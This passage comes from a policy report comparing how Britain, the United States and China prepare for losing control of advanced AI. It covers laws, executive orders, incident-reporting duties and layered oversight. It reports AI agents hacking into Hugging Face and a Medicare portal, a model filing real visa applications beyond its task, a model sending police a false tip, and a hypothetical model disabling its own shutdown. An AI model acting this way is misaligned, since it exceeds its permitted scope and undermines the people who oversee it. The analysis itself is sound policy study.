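A ban would also be difficult to apply. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so a developer could always argue that its model didn't qualify, and a regulator might be able to prove otherwise only after someone had built it. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group that published the MPs' letter, avoids some of this difficulty by also prohibiting intermediate steps, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems.

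Narayan also argued at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Lawyers whom Breese quotes doubt the legal part. John Buyers of the firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position, since a developer can lawfully train on material it owns or licenses. Copying other material without permission exposes a developer to a lawsuit from the owners, but it is probably not a crime. The law also has little effect on training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence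 that the training took place in Britain. Even a strict copyright law would be a poor safeguard against loss of control, because it depends on who owns the training data, not on what the finished model can do.

The claim about infrastructure is more plausible for now, but the Action Plan aimed to expand British computing capacity. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, so British law can apply to some of the people doing frontier research even if the machines they use are elsewhere.

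### The measures of 12 October

On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October Narayan announced measures in a speech at Imperial College London. The table is based on the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day.

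| Measure | What the government undertook to do | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Use frontier AI to find flaws in government systems, extending two pilots that had helped to fix over 1,000 | Needs no new law |
| Essential services | "Explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI risks, including loss of control | Under consideration |
| Incidents involving AI agents | Work out how to respond to them | Planning only |
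| Near misses | "Look at" how to identify and report them | Under consideration |
| Verification | Support organisations that check developers' claims about their systems | Details to follow |
| Model testing | Evaluate the latest models at AISI | Voluntary for companies |

The work on cyber defence was the furthest along of these measures. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a government monitoring service had already cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Faster repairs would help against any attacker, including an AI agent acting on its own.

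The work on agents comes closest to an emergency plan for loss of control. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than those governments are used to, and that responding would require new expertise. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which handles serious cyberattacks, is doing the work with AISI. In October they were still deciding what a response should look like.

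Muncaster reported that the government would amend the Cyber Bill to protect organisations against loss of control, but the Cabinet Office promised only to "explore" doing so. On 30 November the government announced a narrower amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether the bill should cover public services (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

The bill mainly regulates the organisations that attackers might target. It toughens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and requires these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital would have to report it, but the company whose agent did it would not have to unless Parliament added that duty.

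A 24-hour deadline also helps only if somebody notices the attack. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that an intrusion by an OpenAI agent into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. She wants any reporting duty to come with monitoring of agents while they run.

The Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The office did not say how much each would get. Most of these purposes concern attacks in general, so the total is a poor guide to how much Britain spends on preparing for loss of control.

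### Ten gaps

The business committee opened an inquiry on 13 October. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report that Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs had agreed.

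The committee found that Britain has a world-class institute for studying frontier AI but no legislation to govern it. It listed ten gaps, which fall into four groups:

| Task | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Deciding when to act | No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds; no required evidence of safety before release |
| Finding out what is happening | No legal right of access to models; no independent check on safety claims; no mandatory incident reporting; weak protection for whistleblowers |
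| Stopping the danger | No power to restrict or halt deployment; weak controls on training, containment and internal use; too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Putting things right | Inadequate liability and compensation |

#### Access to models

AISI can test a model only if the developer lets it, and developers often do. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs in May 2026 that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. The Trump administration later blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using such models. Testing had resumed by October, and Muncaster names Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models involved.

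AISI therefore needs permission from both the company and the American government. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, which would give companies a reason to cooperate, but it could not force the American government to allow that access. The law would also do little about models that a company uses only internally in California, where some of the summer's incidents began.

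#### Incident reporting

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. Companies have disclosed several, but they chose what to publish and when. A reporting duty is the kind of rule Casper and colleagues would adopt first.

Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as an incident. A rule limited to actual damage would miss an agent that escaped its test environment but did no harm, even though that kind of warning would let officials act in time. Officials would get more reports than they could handle if the rule covered every odd test result.

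#### The power to stop

If AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees, the developer decides. A year before the committee reported, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had also concluded that the government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI emergencies* quotes its description of safeguards based on voluntary commitments as "imperfect and fragile".

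The closest substitute is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In an emergency, it lets ministers make regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, for up to 30 days at a time. Ministers could presumably use them to order a British data centre to disconnect. But the Act requires an emergency that has happened, is happening or is about to happen, so ministers would struggle to justify using it in response to a worrying test result.

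A power to halt deployment would have limits too. The committee observed that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but the company could go on training it and selling it elsewhere. For open-weight models, which Chinese companies increasingly release, the power would be useful only before publication, so the committee treated irreversible release as a separate gap.

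#### What the committee wants

The committee recommended action on every gap and suggested that Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

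The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic proposals. British workplace safety law similarly makes employers responsible for results and leaves many of the methods to them. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, because Parliament would not have to update a list of forbidden capabilities. However, a general duty does not set the level of risk at which a company must act. Each company would decide what precautions were reasonable, and a court might not correct it until after the harm. The first gap the committee identified, the lack of risk thresholds, would therefore still need filling.

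Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and redress in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), but it also found that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Making developers responsible would help address both biased hiring tools and AI agents that hack into hospital systems.

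### Burnham's reply

Ministers normally have two months to answer a committee's report, so a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* should be due in January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him at the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

The AI Security Institute (2026) had sent Burnham a letter the day before. He quoted its view that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which the institute called highly uncertain. The institute also wrote that it had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's measurements of fast-growing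 cyber ability supported the same concern, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Burnham was also responding to a cyberattack that had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. He thought AI had assisted the attack, and told the MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

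He proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact and hopes to secure during the G20 presidency. Under these principles, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The government would also set up a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

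Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. The two cover much of the same ground, including incident reporting and independent checks, but differ in legal force. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but he did not announce a duty to accept that help or a power to stop a model. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and he asked whether companies would go along with the principles. Burnham said some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene because they were becoming worried.

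### Why the government has moved slowly

Ministers have given several reasons for holding back, and some are better than others.

One argument is that AI has so many applications that most of it should be regulated where people use it. Narayan (2026) made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in February. A hospital regulator understands a diagnostic tool better than a general AI regulator would. But in the summer's incidents, agents caused trouble during training and testing, before any customer had used them, so a regulator that waited until customers used them would have acted too late.

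Ministers also wanted to build expertise before making rules. Narayan told Computer Weekly that AISI lets officials understand systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he compared the task with factory inspection. He said Parliament's early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate of four. The comparison is a good one, but it supports the committee as much as the government. The factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, whereas AISI, with over a hundred technical experts, has to ask for access.

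Rules might also go out of date. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a minister told a committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where AI is heading. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* noted that safety standards and the science of AI risk were still immature, and that people disagreed about whether to create a regulator soon or leave it to a later bill. It suggested that ministers might hold interim powers, which would have let the government act while it waited, without committing it to static rules.

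The strongest reason is that Britain cannot solve the problem alone. Narayan said in his speech that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to isolate itself. This is true and justifies the effort at the G20, but it does not explain why Britain has no domestic reporting duty, which would work without a treaty for any company that does business there.

These arguments reflect a concern for growth. Baker warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness", and the Action Plan rested on similar thinking. The business committee accepts the aim and cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. But it argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust, so safety rules could speed up adoption. This is the committee's judgement, and the effect would depend on the rules.

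### The five tests

If AISI tested an unreleased American model in early 2027 and found that it disabled its own shutdown in 5% of trials, the institute could tell the developer and brief ministers. There is no published threshold for judging whether 5% is too many. If the developer decided to release the model anyway, ministers could repeat Narayan's October appeal, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but they could not order the company to stop. If the model then began to disrupt British hospitals, the NCSC would help defend them, using whatever procedures it had by then agreed with AISI.

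| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Pass | Non-aligned AGI in 2021; loss of control and self-improving AI in 2026 |
| Trigger | Fail | AISI measures capabilities, but no result obliges anyone to act |
| Responsible body | Partial | AISI watches for the danger, but no body has the job of stopping it |
| Legal power | Fail | No power over frontier developers, apart from general emergency law |
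| Prepared response | Partial | Planning for incidents involving AI agents began in 2026 |

The 2021 strategy would have passed only the first of the same tests. Most progress since then has been in knowledge, and AISI gives Britain better information about frontier models than most governments have.

The quickest way to create legal powers is probably through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, because it is already before Parliament. Legislators could amend it to require AI developers to report serious incidents and near misses, much as the EU added general-purpose models to a bill already under way. A power to block a dangerous model would fit less easily into a law about protecting essential services, and would probably need the frontier AI bill that Labour promised in 2024.

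## United States: from the AI Action Plan to the Accord on Super Intelligence

British ministers can only ask a frontier developer to hold back a dangerous model. Most leading developers are American, so a binding order would have to come from the US federal government. In 2023 it began to require reports on the most powerful models, but dropped the requirement in 2025. It now relies mainly on voluntary commitments, and binding duties come from individual states.

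### The reporting duties of 2023

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government, describe how it was protecting the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. Running at 40% of its peak, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in about a month:

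10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

Officials learned from the required reports who was training frontier models, but they had no power to stop a training run. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is strong language for a reporting requirement, though Biden's order also covered much else, including civil rights and consumer protection.

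### The AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025 Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, in an order reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code. *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, recommended more than 90 actions under three pillars: faster innovation, more American infrastructure such as data centres and power stations, and leadership in diplomacy and security. A 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, summarizes the plan as a call for "examining and removing onerous regulations".

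The AI Action Plan assigns most of its safety work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It should also examine Chinese models for security flaws and signs of Communist Party influence, and help write standards for AI incident response teams. CAISI depends on developers' cooperation to test frontier models, much as Britain's AISI does.

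The AI Action Plan comes closest to addressing the problem of control in a passage on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a particular output. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain this, which makes advanced AI hard to rely on where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Such research could help people control a superintelligence, but the plan recommends it mainly so that soldiers and officials can trust the systems they use. The plan does not mention AGI and proposes no measures for a model that its developer cannot shut down.

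Work on incidents has moved slowly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, ten months after the plan. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, presents the findings and still lists updating the agency's incident response guidelines as future work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the workshop and the report.

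### Congress asks about AGI

Congress has been more willing to mention AGI. In the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, it told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study which technologies might lead to AGI, how far rival countries have got, and what AGI would mean for military operations. It must also propose how the Pentagon should adopt and oversee systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

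Few governments have ordered work of this kind before the technology exists, but the committee deals with the Pentagon's own use of AI. A recommendation that commanders not rely on an AGI they cannot override, for example, would not affect the company training it.

Some members of Congress want the government to have power over the companies too. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that could block the release of a frontier model if the developer had not guarded against its use in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The bill expired a few weeks later, when that Congress ended.

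In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to submit them to the Energy Department for testing, and could not release them without taking part in the tests. A company that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill lists loss of control as a risk to test for, and would require the department to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. However, the department could block a model only if its developer refused the tests, not if the model failed them. Congress has not passed the bill.

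### California, New York and the attempt to override them

California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

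The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

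New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's, and a fine of up to $3 million for repeated violations. As a result, neither state can order a company to hold back a model because it is dangerous.

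The federal government has tried to remove state AI laws without first passing a comparable federal law. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. In December Trump signed the order that attacked Biden's policy. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

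A single national standard would save engineers from wasting time on fifty state definitions of an incident when they have to respond to one. California and New York have nearly the same rules, so a federal version of those rules would give companies the uniformity they want without removing their duties.

### The order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set the administration's own trigger for frontier models, on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier version out of concern that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026). The requested period of early access to advanced models fell from 90 days in that draft to about a month in the signed order, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

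The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process for models with strong hacking abilities:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model is over that line.
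3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to strengthen their defences before the public gets it.

This resembles an if-then commitment, except that a developer can skip the second step. The order expressly rules out using the process to create a mandatory licence. Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. It would be too short at the British government's old repair time of 50 days, but sufficient at its current eight.

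Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to stay just below it. It also prevents anyone outside government from judging whether the threshold is set sensibly.

The order's process begins when a company is preparing to release a model. It would not have caught the incidents a few weeks later, because many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in training. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But federal hacking law generally requires intent, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge when an agent breaks in without instructions.

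### A new name for AI

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which renamed AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc reports that Trump had first asked his social media followers to choose between that name and "superior intelligence", and that "Super Intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

The change of name does not alter legal duties. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. The official term therefore includes simple systems such as email spam filters. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the term AI.

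Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that the name was already a technical term. American officials who want to plan for AI far beyond human ability now have no official word for it. A good legal definition could fix this by giving systems that surpass people their own category. Trump's 60-day deadline for proposing a definition passed on 28 November. No draft appears to have become public by early December, although the order required the science adviser only to submit one, not to publish it.

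### The accord

The same day, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text fills one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

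| Layer | Task | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems | The engineers who run the model |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Managers who listen to it |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Access that the company grants |
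| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and make sure repairs happen | Reports from the other layers |

Four checks sound much safer than one. If each layer independently missed 20% of serious failures, all four together would miss only

0.2^4 = 0.16%

But the layers are not independent, because the later ones rely mostly on what the company's own monitoring has recorded. If that monitoring missed 20% of failures and left no trace of them, the whole system could miss close to 20%. An outside evaluator with permanent access to the company's systems would reduce this dependence. Amodei has offered this, but the accord does not require as much.

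The board committee addresses a problem that became public the same day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the internal team gives such warnings a second route, but it would help only if the directors were willing to overrule the executives during a commercial race.

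The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no threshold at which a company must stop and no penalty for leaving. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

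### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

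Its first case arrived within days. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model had submitted 20 visa applications on the department's website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that nobody had hacked or tricked the model.

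The Force responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but did not specify a penalty or any means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

A week later, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA (which protects civilian networks and infrastructure), published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. This conflicts with the Force's statement that reporting was compulsory. Without a law or regulation behind that statement, reporting is probably optional.

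The guidance is still the most precise document the federal government has published on control. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits on its task or the measures that ensure human oversight. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The guidance also has a category for near misses, which could reveal a pattern of failures before one causes damage. Other practices for companies include preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and strengthening containment before restarting an agent.

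The state laws are binding but much narrower:

| Source of the duty | What to report | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | None specified |

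The visa applications injured nobody and were far from a catastrophe, so Anthropic probably did not have to report them under California's law. They look very much like a control incident under the federal definition, but that definition has no legal force. A law that combined the federal definition with California's penalties would close most of this gap.

A deadline that starts at discovery would not make companies notice incidents sooner. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Such a deadline would have made little difference, because most of the delay came before the company discovered the incident.

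Hoefer also warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors can use honest reports against a company, since the reports record what it knew and when. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. Congress could offer AI companies comparable protection for prompt reports of near misses, while leaving them liable for actual harm.

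*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing the system companies will use to report breaches and other incidents. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting.

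Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Force may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. Clayton knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA works because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, so expulsion ends a firm's business. An AI company would lose very little by leaving a purely voluntary body.

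### The argument over voluntary rules

The administration's main argument is that rules would slow American companies while China caught up. On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In September, the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, applied the argument internationally when he warned the UN Security Council against new global institutions that could constrain innovation.

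The concern about China counts most against a licence that could hold up training for months, and much less against a duty to report incidents, which takes a few people a few days. Even the 90-day wait in the abandoned draft would have delayed a model's release, not the training of the next one. Its main cost would have been lost sales, although sales help pay for research.

Officials can also point to the speed of voluntary arrangements. The companies signed the accord within about three months of the break-in at Hugging Face, and detailed guidance followed in October. The EU needed more than four years to bring in its duties for general-purpose models. California complicates this argument because it passed a binding law in one year.

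Critics reply that until the government can assess advanced AI independently, its strategy will rest on companies' assurances that their own systems are safe (India Narrative report, summarised in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, 2026). This is somewhat too harsh, because CAISI and the NSA have technical expertise and test models. But they test only what developers choose to give them. A company that expected an embarrassing result could decline to submit its model, and the government would find out what it had missed only after something went wrong.

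Voluntary rules also have the least effect on the companies that most need them. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself. A company less inclined to report, or one that never signed the accord, still has almost no federal legal duties specific to frontier AI.

### What a full strategy would have to decide

In the RAND paper *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) describe the Action Plan as a wide-ranging outline of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages. They argue that the country still lacks a comprehensive strategy for the changes AI could bring, up to and including AGI and superintelligence. To help officials think about one, they set out six archetypal strategies and some no-regret steps that could serve as a foundation.

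Comparing whole strategies exposes conflicts that a list of 90 actions can hide. The Action Plan encourages American companies to release open-weight models so that the rest of the world builds on them. The June order tries to give defenders a month's head start on dangerous hacking abilities. If a company openly released the weights of a model with such abilities, nobody could recall them after the month was up. A government with a single strategy would have to state which aim takes priority, perhaps by encouraging open weights only for models below the NSA's threshold.

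The United States also faces a larger choice. It could try to build superintelligence first, as Aschenbrenner urged, deter everyone from building it, or seek an agreement to delay it. Each option requires different preparations, such as secrecy and hardened data centres for a race, or sites that foreign inspectors can examine for an agreement. The administration speaks of dominance but has also agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and it has not said which would take priority if they conflicted.

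Mazarr and Agachi suggest that national power depends on how fully a country applies AI across business, education, government and the armed forces. If they are right, the United States could lead by using existing models well, so it could be more cautious in developing frontier models than its talk of a race implies.

### The five tests

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Pass | Control incidents in federal guidance; loss of control in California's law; AGI in the defence act |
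| Trigger | Partial | The NSA's threshold leads only to voluntary steps, and California's incident definition only to a report |
| Responsible body | Partial | The NSA, CAISI and the Force share the work, but none has the job of stopping a dangerous model |
| Legal power | Partial | California can fine a company that hides a serious incident; no law written for frontier AI lets anyone halt one |
| Prepared response | Partial | Ten voluntary practices for companies, but no published plan for a system its developer cannot stop |

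The United States does slightly better than Britain on these tests, mostly because of California. The difference in what the two governments could do in an emergency is larger, because nearly all the relevant companies and much of their hardware are within reach of American courts and police.

The AI Futures Project would have the government use existing powers to impose a slowdown, but those powers come from laws written for other purposes, and a company could challenge their use in court while its model kept running. The decision would also rest with the president, who could act within hours or not at all, and no test result would require action. Officials have no published procedure for carrying out such an order.

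## China: loss of control in official frameworks, and talks with Washington

Chinese officials can put far more pressure on their AI companies than American officials can, so they have a better chance of carrying out any plan they make. Since 2024 they have described loss of control in official documents. But most of those documents are guidance, and China's binding AI rules are mainly about other risks.

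### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

Under the plan, officials were to watch AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and to keep its development safe and controllable. The plan called for a system to monitor AI security and give early warning. It also listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together. It did not define the phrase, which could refer to machines turning against people. The plan set targets for the size of the industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030, but no similar targets for AI's dangers.

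### Two safety frameworks

The loss-of-control scenario became explicit in September 2024, when a national standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released the first AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters would not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

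Self-awareness is the least useful item on that list. Nobody knows how to test for it, whereas engineers can detect an agent copying itself to another company's servers, which it can do without being aware of anything.

An expanded framework in September 2025 added that AI's intelligence might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" before the rest of the scenario unfolded. Such a leap would leave regulators little time to adjust the rules, which strengthens the case for planning ahead. The framework also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose".

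Neither framework specifies when anyone must act. The 2024 text recommends registering systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reach "a certain threshold", but gives no figure. The 2025 text grades risk on five levels, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Officials would still have to judge which level a system belongs to.

The frameworks set no penalties for companies that ignore them, but they matter because Chinese regulators often test an idea as guidance before making it firmer. For example, the security requirements for chatbots began as a technical document in early 2024 and became a national standard in 2025.

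### Which rules bind companies

| Document | Whom it binds | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Nobody | Nothing |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public | The CAC and other regulators, which can order a company to suspend a service |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Mainly organisations that run networks | Fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) |
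| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Developers, in principle | Existing laws, since guidelines usually carry no penalties |
| National emergency plan and five-year plan | Officials | The government's own chain of command |

The generative AI measures have the most force. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must assess its security and register it with the CAC. Under the 2024 technical document, the company asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. China already has a numerical trigger for AI, but it applies to what a chatbot tells people, including about politics. The measures exempt models not offered to the public. They would not have covered OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, many of which were still in training.

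The guidelines on agents, which the CAC issued jointly with other agencies, deal more directly with control. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and call for users to keep the final decision. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. That phrase seems to mean an agent that goes wrong while doing its job, which is a much smaller problem than an AI that competes with people for power. But a developer who can reliably stop an agent that goes wrong has had some practice for the larger problem.

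The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time, in an article that commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives developers no new duties. The law's largest fines apply when an organisation's security failure has very serious consequences, such as disabling critical infrastructure.

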